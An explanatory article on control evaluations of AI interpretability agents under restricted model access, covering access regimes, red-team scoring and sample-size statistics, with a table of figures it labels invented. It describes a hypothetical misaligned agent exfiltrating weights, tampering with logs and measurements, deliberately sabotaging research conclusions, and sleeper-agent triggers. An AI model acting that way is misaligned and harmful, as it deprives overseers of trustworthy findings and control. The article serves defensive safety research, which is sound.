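# Control evaluations of AI interpretability agents: measuring safety and usefulness under restricted model access

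## What interpretability agents do and why their access is a safety question

An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on another AI model, the target model, to explain how that model behaves or works internally. The agent usually consists of a general-purpose language model, called the backbone, and a program that connects it to research tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes human expertise as the bottleneck in interpretability research, because working out what the parts of a model do in a single task has typically taken several researchers substantial time.

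An interpretability agent needs some access to the target model, ranging from sending it prompts to having its full weights. A control evaluation tests what would happen if the agent used that access against the people running it. For a given set of permissions, the evaluation measures how often the agent could do a particular kind of harm and how much valid research it would still deliver.

### Weights, activations and the basic tools

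A language model is a very long calculation. Its weights are the learned numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and whoever copies them has the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces afresh for each input. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mainly carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block known as an MLP, which mainly transforms information at a single position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalisation) as

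$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what any one component put in.

Several standard tools only read. The logit lens takes the residual stream at some middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the last normalisation and $W_U$ the matrix that turns activations into scores for words. The result is roughly the word the model would predict if the calculation stopped there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as sentiment, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, $z$, nearly all of them zero for any given input,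 and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps few features active. Some features match recognisable concepts, so that a person can label them. All three tools share a weakness: they can find information in the activations that the model never goes on to use.

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene on it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the average difference between activations for a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering has made models less sycophantic.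 Unlike these interventions, which end with the run, edits to the weights persist. Barez and colleagues call editing double-edged because a method that removes a false belief from a model can also plant one, and a more precise edit is harder to notice. They cite this as a reason for access control and audits.

The tools that give the best evidence about a model generally require permission to alter it, at least during a run.

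### One cycle of an agent's work

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that illustrates this routine. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, and explained the components of a circuit one at a time. A circuit is the subset of a model's attention heads and MLPs that carries out a particular task. In one of the tasks, the model being studied is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

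The agent begins with logit-lens readings and attention patterns (records of which earlier words a head draws on) for ten prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and specifies the next experiments, with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. To test whether one head tracked grammatical roles or the idea of giving, the agent wrote a new prompt with a company and a client in place of the two people. In another case, it wrote a sentence in which both people act, to see how the head handled the ambiguity. The loop ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment. Its report briefly describes the component's function and gives the main evidence. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, and the whole study took 6,382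 calls. A supervisor could read all of those calls, but doing so would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

This agent never accesses the target model directly. It chooses from a menu of four functions and supplies the arguments. Other designs give the agent more freedom. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) must test every hypothesis with a causal experiment. It first commits to a plan that states the procedure, the inputs and the result to expect if the hypothesis is right. The next step turns the plan into Python code that works on the model's internals. Such code can do far more than the four functions. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which the human supplies only a topic. One agent proposes hypotheses, another implements experiments from a library of 32 methods, a third checks the validity of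 the results, and a fourth decides what to revise.

The most ambitious design is still only a proposal. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes a doctor who spots a wrong assumption in a medical model's diagnosis and says so in plain language. An interpretability agent turns the complaint into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the components responsible, compares the side effects of several editing methods, permanently changes the model, and reports what it changed and how well the change generalises. This is appealing because the correction carries over to later patients. But the same agent makes the edit and reports on it, an arrangement that auditors in most other fields would not accept.

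### Why the backbone may be untrusted

Some reasons to distrust these agents are ordinary. Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report positive results selectively or shape an explanation to suit the user, and that relying on a single backbone model spreads its systematic errors to everything it analyses. Haklay and colleagues found a subtler problem. When they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without any experiments, it listed the relevant heads and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original publication's terms. They then replaced a growing share of the experimental results with scrambled values, and accuracy hardly fell until that share passed 70 per cent. The test could not distinguish whether the agent was relying on memory or recovering the signal from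 the remaining results. A reader of the final report would have been even less able to judge how far the conclusion rested on the experiments.

Nothing in that case suggests intent. The more serious worry is that the backbone is misaligned and conceals goals that conflict with those of its operators. Researchers have deliberately built models of this general kind, called "sleeper agents", which behave normally in one context (such as when the prompt gives the year as 2023) and follow a hidden, harmful policy in another. Ordinary testing can miss such a policy if it never includes the trigger. A developer that cannot rule this out for its backbone has reason to take precautions, even without evidence that the backbone is hostile.

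Untrusted workers can usually be kept away from valuable assets, but an interpretability agent has to study one. The weights of a leading model are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The model may also be dangerous, either because a team wants to examine it before adding safeguards or because it is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The findings can be sensitive too, since an explanation of how a model comes to refuse harmful requests is useful to anyone who wants it to stop refusing.

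An interpretability agent may have to investigate a version of itself, because a developer's strongest model is likely to be both its best research assistant and the model it most needs to understand. If that model has a hidden goal, a sibling or successor used to investigate it may well share the goal, and would then have a reason not to reveal it.

Published work on these agents has mostly avoided the problem by studying models that don't need guarding. Haklay and colleagues, for example, studied Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B and two sizes of GPT-2, which are all small by current standards and have long been in circulation.

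### Three classes of attack

A hostile agent could do damage of three kinds, and they call for different defences.

Exfiltration moves the weights, or other protected data, out of the system that holds them. Once the weights are out, the developer loses control over who has the model and what they do with it. Filters and monitors run outside the model, so anyone with a copy can run it without them. Barez and colleagues make this point about weights that a developer publishes deliberately, and they consider such a release difficult if not impossible to roll back. Theft leaves the developer in the same position.

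Tampering is an unauthorised change to the target model, the tools, the logs or the measurements, all of which other people will rely on later. An altered target model may go on to serve customers, and an altered tool will mislead the next investigator. Altering the logs is especially harmful because people would need them to discover the other changes. Unlike theft, tampering can in principle be reversed, but only if someone kept a clean copy and has a reason to compare it with the current version.

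A sabotaged conclusion is a research finding that the agent makes wrong on purpose. It undermines decisions that rest on the finding, such as whether a model is safe to release. The agent doesn't have to steal anything or change any file. It needs only permission to write the report, which an operator can't withdraw and still have a research assistant. Sabotage is also hard to tell from an honest mistake. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and concludes that there is none. They present this as overconfidence, but an agent could produce the same report by deliberately choosing a 30 per cent that leaves out any such mechanism. Their remedy is to state exactly how much the analysis covered. This works well against overconfidence but less well against sabotage, because the agent under suspicion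 is also the one reporting the coverage.

The classes can combine, as when an agent tampers with a measurement to support a false conclusion. The distinction still matters for access because removing permissions should substantially reduce exfiltration and tampering, but there is much less reason to expect it to stop sabotage. It could even make sabotage harder to catch if honest checkers also lose the evidence they need.

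### What a control evaluation measures

In a control evaluation, a blue team sets the safeguards, which cover what the agent may read, change, run and send out, and who or what watches it. A red team plays the misaligned agent. It may instruct or train a model to attack, or design the attack strategy itself, and it normally knows what the safeguards are. The agent then works through realistic research tasks while trying to cause one specified harm without the blue team stopping it or noticing in time.

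A referee who belongs to neither team should score the evaluation. The referee decides in advance what counts as a successful attack and holds the correct answers to the research tasks. Scoring sabotage requires a referee because only someone who knows the truth about the target can tell whether a conclusion is false. Model organisms are useful here because their hidden behaviour is built in deliberately, so a report that misses it is wrong.

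A control evaluation produces a safety score and a usefulness score. The safety score is the rate at which attacks of a given class succeed, so lower is safer. The usefulness score measures the quality or quantity of valid research the agent produces under the same restrictions. Either score is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. For example, denying the agent all access prevents theft but also prevents it from discovering anything.

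Whereas the discussion so far concerns what an agent could do, a propensity test measures what it would do. Testers put the model in a situation where misbehaviour is possible, without altering its motives, and count how often it misbehaves. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at about 0.3 per cent. That is reassuring only if real use resembles the test, and a model may change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. A control evaluation is much less exposed to this problem because the red team supplies the bad intentions.

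The safety score in a control evaluation depends on the red team's skill. A weak red team makes any safeguard look good, and a real misaligned model might find a strategy that no one on the red team considered. The method is also pessimistic by design. It may lead a developer to restrict an agent that would never have done anything wrong, and those restrictions lower the usefulness score.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this for interpretability agents. The closest work checks for errors rather than malice. *Mechanist* uses both its own verification agent and an independent review by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to find flaws in the research. Barez and colleagues propose five layers of guardrails for automated interpretability, including human review of a random sample of explanations and tests on features that auditors have built to fool the pipeline. Those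 tests make the target adversarial, but none of the five layers includes a test in which someone plays the investigating agent as an adversary.

The evidence on restricting access therefore has to come from several partial sources. A hard export limit makes it possible to calculate the maximum amount of data that can leave a system, whatever the agent intends. Benchmarks of the agents' research quality help measure usefulness, and comparisons of agents with and without access to a model's internals show how much that access helps them. Simulated tests cover sabotage, though many measure how likely agents are to attempt it. Real incidents show agents exceeding their permissions outside simulations, but they can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

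## Levels of access, from chat to full weights

Some interpretability agents, such as the one Haklay and colleagues built, choose from a fixed set of options, while others write their own code. A control evaluation has to distinguish these cases, and the usual labels (black, grey and white box) are too coarse for that.

### Three levels, and two meanings of "grey-box"

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels. The scheme is designed for outside evaluators, whom a developer lets test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, but most of it also applies to agents.

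Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. It can also include extras such as the model's written reasoning or a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, including activations and log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can also change activations and fine-tune with a custom loss function, their own formula for measuring error. They also get gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each internal value changed slightly. Under this scheme, tools that only read activations, such as probes, need grey-box access, and activation patching and steering need white-box access.

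A developer can give evaluators white-box access in this sense through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Some information still leaks. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which log-probabilities revealed details of a model's size and architecture, and they warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct some of the parameters.

They treat information about the model and time to study it separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. For an agent that can make thousands of calls, a cap on queries probably matters more than a deadline. Information matters at least as much for an agent as for a person, because an agent that knows how its monitors work has a better chance of evading them.

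*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the same terms differently, for investigations after an AI system has caused harm. Its grey-box investigator has the deployment logs, the prompts and the record of an agent's tool calls, but can't see inside the model. In one example, a financial firm investigates why an assistant it bought from another company started recommending a fraudulent product. In a control evaluation, this definition of grey-box access fits a monitor reading the agent's transcript better than it fits the agent. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore include or exclude activations, depending on which definition the parties had in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes levels, but they grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

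The three-level scheme leaves out much of what matters for agents. It puts reading activations and fine-tuning on the same level, although an agent could be allowed to read activations without changing the model, or to fine-tune the model without seeing its internals. It also doesn't distinguish agents that write their own programs from those that choose from predefined operations, and it doesn't limit where the results may go.

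### Four rights and six regimes

Access arrangements differ in what the agent may read, what it may change, what code it may run, and what it may send out. Data first passes from the server that holds the weights to the agent's workspace, and may then pass from the workspace to the outside world. A developer can limit either transfer, or both.

The table shows how these four rights apply in six regimes. The entries for remote code and remote training describe what a careful developer might allow. The closest existing services, nnsight and Tinker, allow more.

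| Access regime | Read | Change | Run | Send out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The target's text | Only the prompt | Nothing | The target's replies |
| Fixed tools | Results of listed measurements | Nothing, or listed interventions that end with the run | Listed functions, with the agent's arguments | Short readings and tables |
| Feature queries | Values and labels of SAE features | Nothing, or one feature's strength during a run | Nothing | A few feature values per query |
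| Remote code on activations | Activations and gradients for the agent's own prompts | Activations during a run | Short programs made of approved operations | Whatever the program saves, up to a cap |
| Remote training | Text, log-probabilities and losses | A trainable add-on to the weights | Loss functions on the agent's own machine | Samples and scores, but no weights |
| Direct weights | Everything | Everything | Anything | Anything the network lets through, including the weights |

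Chat access is enough for useful behavioural work. An agent can change the year in a prompt and count how often a suspected sleeper agent changes its behaviour, but it can't use activation patching to find the components that respond to the year. Exfiltration and tampering become much harder, because the agent can't copy the weights directly and no prompt can make a lasting change to the target. Sabotage doesn't become much harder, because an agent that knows the trigger year can test every year except that one. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, so an honest agent could easily miss the trigger too. A checker with only chat access would struggle to tell sabotage from an honest failure.

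Fixed tools let the agent inspect the target's internals without writing code. For any prompt it writes, it can look up which earlier words an attention head draws on, but it can't train a probe for grammatical role, because that takes the raw activations from many examples. Each request consists of a function name and a few arguments, which leaves little room to attack the server and makes it easy to keep a complete log. This limits the opportunities for both theft and tampering. It also helps a little against sabotage, since a checker can repeat any call and compare the readings, so the agent would have to mislead through its choice of prompts and its account of the results.

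A feature interface is more open-ended, letting the agent submit any text and get back the SAE features active on it, along with their labels. SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark of agents' research, uses a narrow interface of this kind. An agent could check whether a feature for flattery becomes active before the model endorses a user's mistake. But an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and the part it fails to rebuild, $h - D(z)$, stays on the server, so the agent can't investigate whether an important mechanism lies there. Because nearly all features are zero on any given text, each reply reveals much less than the full activations would, which limits exfiltration. Keeping features and labels read-only also protects the measurements from tampering. However, a saboteur could use the SAE's gaps as an excuse, reporting that it found no deceptive feature in the SAE even when the model has one.

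### Remote code: nnsight

nnsight is an open-source Python library for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs those experiments on large models it has already loaded, so that researchers don't each need the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, designed the two to work together.

A researcher starts with a prompt and writes ordinary Python that refers to the model's internal values as though the model had already computed them. In the original design, nnsight turns this code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where each belongs in the model's calculation. The server performs these operations as the model runs and returns the values the researcher chose to save. The paper's worked example sets a few neurons to new values and reads out the next word.

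An agent can do activation patching if its program can save an activation from one prompt and insert it during another. If the server withholds the weights, the agent can't study the weight matrices, for example to work out from them alone which information one attention head could pass to another. It also can't make an edit that lasts beyond the run.

NDIF doesn't impose that restriction. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* says users can access model parameters as well as activations and gradients. That is reasonable for a service built around open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a developer with a secret model would have to remove access to the parameters. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, current versions of the nnsight library let users read, edit and save any internal value, and run the same experiment on a laptop or remotely. NDIF also supplies instructions for coding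 agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so it evidently expects AI systems to use the library.

A restricted version would make theft harder, because the weights stay on the server. It would also protect the target from lasting changes. However, the agent now writes the code that produces the measurements. It could, for example, average over the wrong words and accurately report the program's output, even though that number is misleading about the model. Running the program again would give the same number, so a checker would have to read the code and understand why it was wrong.

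### Remote training: Tinker

Tinker is a model fine-tuning service that the AI company Thinking Machines launched as a private beta in October 2025. It became generally available that December (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The user writes a training loop on an ordinary computer, and the service does the heavy computation on its own machines.

Tinker trains models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large weight matrix $W$, it leaves $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds. Leaving out a scaling factor,

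$$W' = W + BA,$$

where, for a square matrix of width $d$, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, 32 by default in Tinker. If $d$ is 8,192, $W$ contains about 67 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain about 524,000, or less than 1 per cent as many. A user can thus own the add-on without ever holding the base model.

Users can also choose their own loss function. Normally that would require running their code next to the weights, but the method in Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* avoids this. The server calculates the log-probabilities $\ell_i$ of the words in question and sends them to the user. The user's computer works out the loss $L$ and how it changes with each log-probability, $g_i = \partial L/\partial \ell_i$, and returns only those numbers. The server then differentiates a simple weighted sum, holding the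 $g_i$ fixed. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i g_i\,\ell_i(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers in training. The result is exactly the gradient that the user's code would have produced on the server. It takes 1.5 times as much computation and up to three times as long.

Thinking Machines' more recent *ServiceClient* documentation qualifies this separation. It describes an early-stage feature that uploads a custom loss function and runs it on servers that support it. The function may use only PyTorch (the standard library for neural networks) and basic mathematics, and it can't branch on the data or bring in outside values. The check it describes for these rules runs in the user's software. A developer who adapted the design for untrusted agents would want the server to repeat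 the check, because a hostile agent may control its own side of the connection.

Tinker also lets users download the weights they have trained, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, and Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* includes a method for saving them in formats that other software can read. These weights are an add-on to the base model and are of little use to a thief who lacks it, though they could still carry other protected information. A private version of the service should at least block any export that merges the add-on with the base model.

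Tinker currently offers only open-weight models, so it has no secret base models to protect. The largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and even Thinking Machines' own Inkling 2 Small has public weights, according to the company's *What's new*. For AI control, Tinker matters mainly as a design that a developer could copy for internal use.

An interpretability agent could use such an interface to fine-tune a model on a small set of examples and see whether a hidden behaviour appears. It couldn't train a probe or trace a circuit, because none of the listed methods returns activations. Compared with remote code, remote training therefore lets the agent make lasting changes to a model but see much less of how it works. Exfiltration and tampering with the base model become harder, but the agent can still tamper with the version it trains. It could also sabotage an experiment by choosing training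 data that keeps the hidden behaviour from appearing.

### Direct weights

An agent with the weights on its own machine can run any experiment the hardware permits. It can compare two versions of a model matrix by matrix, or make permanent edits of the kind Barez proposed. This level of access does not narrow any of the three classes of attack, so the developer has to rely on safeguards around the agent, such as monitors and a limit on outgoing data.

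It also loses the guarantee of a complete record. Redwood Research's October 2025 post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that people who can run a model themselves can do so without logging its outputs, train it in secret, or practise deceiving a copy of the model that monitors them. The post gives an "informed guess" that 90 per cent of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies work on machines with access to the weights. It first discusses human insiders, then applies the whole argument to misaligned AI agents.

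### Whether interpretability needs the weights

The post mainly argues that most machine-learning research at these companies could go ahead without direct access to dangerous weights, meaning those of models more capable than any available at the time. An interface like Tinker's could support some projects, including most work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and studies of how training affects a model's personality. Other projects need closer access, but only to models that pose little danger. For instance, engineers can use an early, weak version of a model to work on making software run faster, and much research on the initial stage of training already uses small models.

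Tinker's restriction to LoRA doesn't seem to be a fundamental obstacle. Redwood Research expected that the same kind of interface could train all of a model's weights, and Together AI's *API Reference* now lists full-weight sessions as an option. The efficiency of this kind of interface is less certain, because each training step is slowed by extra network trips, but a shared server can save computation by handling several users' requests together.

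Redwood had some stake in the product. The post discloses that Thinking Machines gave Redwood early access in return for bug reports and permission to mention its name in the launch announcement. The post's argument doesn't depend on Tinker's commercial success, but its estimates of how researchers work are one person's informed guesses. It also leaves two dangers unresolved. An attacker might break into the servers, though the author considers them much easier to defend than weights in everyday use. A user might also train a model to misbehave without the interface's monitors noticing, and the author was unsure whether anyone could prevent that.

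Interpretability is the main exception to the claim. Its researchers want to look inside the most capable models, and a small substitute may lack the behaviour that makes a large model worth studying. According to the post, moving everyone else to an interface is still valuable, because if only 10 per cent of researchers need the weights, a security team can concentrate on them. Interpretability agents would be in that 10 per cent and would get the closest supervision.

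Several commenters replied that the exception was smaller than it looked. One thought a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models would be possible if researchers could store residual-stream activations and add vectors to the stream, even at a single layer. Another said the field had largely moved from intricate experiments on individual attention heads to the residual stream. On this view, an interface needs only a few simple operations on activations and can limit each user to activations from their own prompts.

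The tools already described partly support the commenters. Probes and SAEs work on stored residual-stream activations, and steering adds a vector to them. The logit lens also needs $W_U$, which is part of the weights, but the server could apply that matrix and return only the most likely words. The circuit analysis by Haklay and colleagues required more access because it relied on the attention patterns of individual heads. Permanent edits and direct comparisons of weight matrices would need still more. However, this covers only a handful of methods and doesn't show how often researchers need each one. One commenter suggested going through the important techniques systematically, but nobody appears to have done so.

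Activations also take up a lot of storage. A million activations of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes a number, take up 20 gigabytes, and training an SAE commonly requires hundreds of millions. Letting an agent download them would weaken the limit on outgoing data, and one commenter wondered whether enough of them might reveal something about the weights. The natural solution is to analyse the activations where they are stored and return only the result, but then the agent's code has to run close to the model.

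Tinker, as it stood in 2025, was attractive for security because no user's code ran on the machine with the weights. Running users' experiments remotely loses that advantage. One commenter argued that it could still be workable, because nnsight reduced each experiment to a graph of simple operations and its engineers saw little risk of malicious code. But the commenter conceded that this exposed far more to attack than running no user code, and so might not be worth it.

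nnsight's later development makes that concern more serious. Since a release in January 2026, it has sent experiments to the server as Python source code, with a whitelist of the modules that the code may use. Source code makes the library more convenient because the user and the server no longer need the same version of Python. It also gives the server more to check than a short list of mathematical operations would. A developer protecting a secret model could go back to the shorter list and add operations only when a project needed them, accepting that some experiments would have to wait for a person to approve the tool.

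## How safety and usefulness are scored together

To choose between access regimes, a developer can run the same agent on the same tasks under each regime, giving it honest instructions in some runs and hostile ones in others.

### Running the comparison

The blue team first sets the research tasks and the regimes. For each regime, it records the agent's permissions, its monitor, how suspicious a run must look before the monitor stops it, and who reviews the final report. These are all part of the system being tested. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) makes the same point about deployment in general: developers deploy a model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards, so they can conclude little from testing the model alone.

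In one test from Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), a model tried to slip harmful bugs past a second model that reviewed its code. The attacker succeeded about 10 per cent of the time when Claude 3 Opus was the reviewer, and about 1 per cent with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who upgraded the reviewer halfway through a comparison could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for the effect of restricting access.

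The agent then does the research under an honest policy, which tells it to answer each question as well as it can. The safeguards stay on, so a regime gets no credit for a task if the monitor wrongly stops the run. The usefulness score is the share of tasks on which the referee judges the answer valid.

The red team makes separate runs for each class of attack, because an agent stealing the weights will behave differently from one misleading its readers. The referee also needs a different definition of success for each class. For exfiltration, success might mean moving more than a set amount of protected data out of the system. For tampering, it might mean making an unauthorised change that nobody notices before someone relies on the altered file.

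Sabotage is harder to score because honest agents also reach false conclusions, and reviewers accept some of them. The referee therefore needs a baseline from the honest runs. If reviewers accept a false conclusion in 15 per cent of honest runs and 20 per cent of sabotage runs, the red team has raised the rate by only 5 percentage points.

Each regime gets a usefulness score and three attack rates. On a plot with usefulness on the horizontal axis and one attack rate on the vertical axis, better regimes lie further right and lower down. The developer can discard any regime that another beats on every score. Choosing among the rest means trading some usefulness for safety.

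### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. The narrow interface could offer either fixed tools or feature queries. The red team makes 60 runs for each class of attack under each regime, or 720 in total.

| Regime (invented figures) | Usefulness | Exfiltration | Tampering | Sabotaged conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 35% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Narrow interface | 50% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 14 of 60 (23%) |
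| Remote code | 55% | 2 of 60 (3%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Direct weights | 60% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Moving from chat to the narrow interface adds 15 points of usefulness and leads to two more sabotaged conclusions, but no theft or tampering. Remote code adds 5 points, but the red team steals data twice and tampers successfully five times. Direct weights add another 5 points with a much larger increase in successful attacks, as thefts rise from 2 to 20 and successful tampering from 5 to 25.

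None of the four regimes can be ruled out, because each riskier regime is also more useful. A fifth regime with 45 per cent usefulness, 1 theft, 2 cases of tampering and 15 sabotaged conclusions would be ruled out, because the narrow interface is better on all four measures.

Restricting access does little to prevent sabotaged conclusions. Moving from direct weights to chat eliminates the observed thefts and tampering but only 4 of the 16 sabotaged conclusions, and it lowers usefulness by 25 points. A developer mainly worried about sabotage would probably do better to focus on checking conclusions. These figures were invented on the assumption that an agent can mislead its readers under any access regime, so they are not evidence for that assumption.

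### Why a combined score needs weights

A developer may want to reduce the four scores to one. The simplest way is to subtract the attack rates from usefulness:

$$S = U - w_E r_E - w_T r_T - w_S r_S,$$

where $U$ is usefulness and $r_E$, $r_T$ and $r_S$ are the rates of exfiltration, tampering and sabotage, all in percentage points. Each weight $w$ is the number of points of usefulness that the developer would give up to lower that attack rate by one point.

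If all three scoring weights are equal in the invented example, direct access to the model's weights scores best when their shared value is below about 0.08, remote code from there to 0.375, the narrow interface from 0.375 to 4.5, and chat above 4.5. Any of the four regimes can therefore rank first on the same data. Equal scoring weights are also hard to defend, because a developer can correct a false conclusion it later discovers but can't recall stolen model weights.

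A plain average of the attack rates doesn't avoid the problem, since it implicitly weights them equally. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested attacks that hide instructions in data an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but success rates varied widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

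Srivastava rejects composite scores. His method doesn't put a price on non-monetary harms, and no business benefit can offset an absolute prohibition. A developer could apply this approach by setting a maximum rate for each of the three classes of attack and picking the most useful regime that stays within all three limits. These caps are crude, because a regime that slightly exceeds one fails however useful it is, but they show which harms the developer is prepared to accept. The developer should set its caps or weights before seeing the results, so that it can't choose numbers that favour the regime it already wanted.

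### What 60 runs can establish

A score of 0 out of 60 looks better than it is. If an attack succeeds at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ independent runs without a success is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 60 runs the limit is 4.9 per cent, so the narrow interface could let through nearly one theft in 20 and still produce the zero in the table. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If the developer had capped exfiltration at 1 per cent, these runs alone wouldn't justify approving any of the four regimes, including chat.

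The evidence for some differences between regimes is also weak. If remote code and the narrow interface were equally easy to steal from, two thefts would both occur under remote code about a quarter of the time by chance. The difference in tampering is better supported, since the equivalent chance for five successes is about 3 per cent. For sabotage, the gap between direct weights and chat is 7 points, with a margin of error of about ±15 points, so the restriction might have no effect or might cut sabotage by 20 points. Showing that access hardly matters would take many more runs.

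These calculations assume the runs are independent. Kaur warns that an attacker who makes a hundred attempts, adapting each to the last, has completed only one trial. To get a second, the red team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Runs on the same target model also tend to give similar results. Suppose the 60 runs covered only six target models, with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By a standard correction, they would provide about as much information as 32 independent runs, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 9 per cent.

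The number of clean runs a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. A clean record then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing an attack rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent to that standard takes 915 clean runs. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it takes 9,204.

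Few developers could afford that many long agent runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a possible shortcut in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each query triggers a harmful behaviour, then track how the highest probability grows as they sample more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. However, the method forecasts a model's responses to a growing number of queries, whereas a hostile agent could wait for one unusually good opportunity.

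### From one run to many

Even a low attack success rate makes at least one success likely over enough tasks. At 1 per cent per task, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tasks is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. When CAISI tried each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded, so at least some of the tasks must have had a much lower chance of success than the average.

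An attack's chance of success also depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks that consist of several steps in a fixed order. For example, an agent might have 100 attempts in all to complete a four-step attack, with a 1 per cent chance of completing a step on each attempt. Its chance of finishing is below one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about 1.8 per cent if it keeps the steps it has completed.

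The same test results can therefore support very different claims. In one example, the evaluators test each of four steps ten times and see no successes. They can then be 97.5 per cent confident that the risk of a completed attack is at most 1 per cent over up to 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if progress persists. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did in tests from the starting points the evaluators prepared.

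An interpretability agent that keeps its files and notes between tasks may be able to use them to save progress on a long attack. Clearing its workspace would make such an attack harder, but the developer would get no credit for this in an evaluation made up of separate single-task runs. At least some red-team runs should therefore span several tasks.

### Measuring the gap in usefulness

The usefulness scores need even more data. For two regimes with scores near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

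$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}},$$

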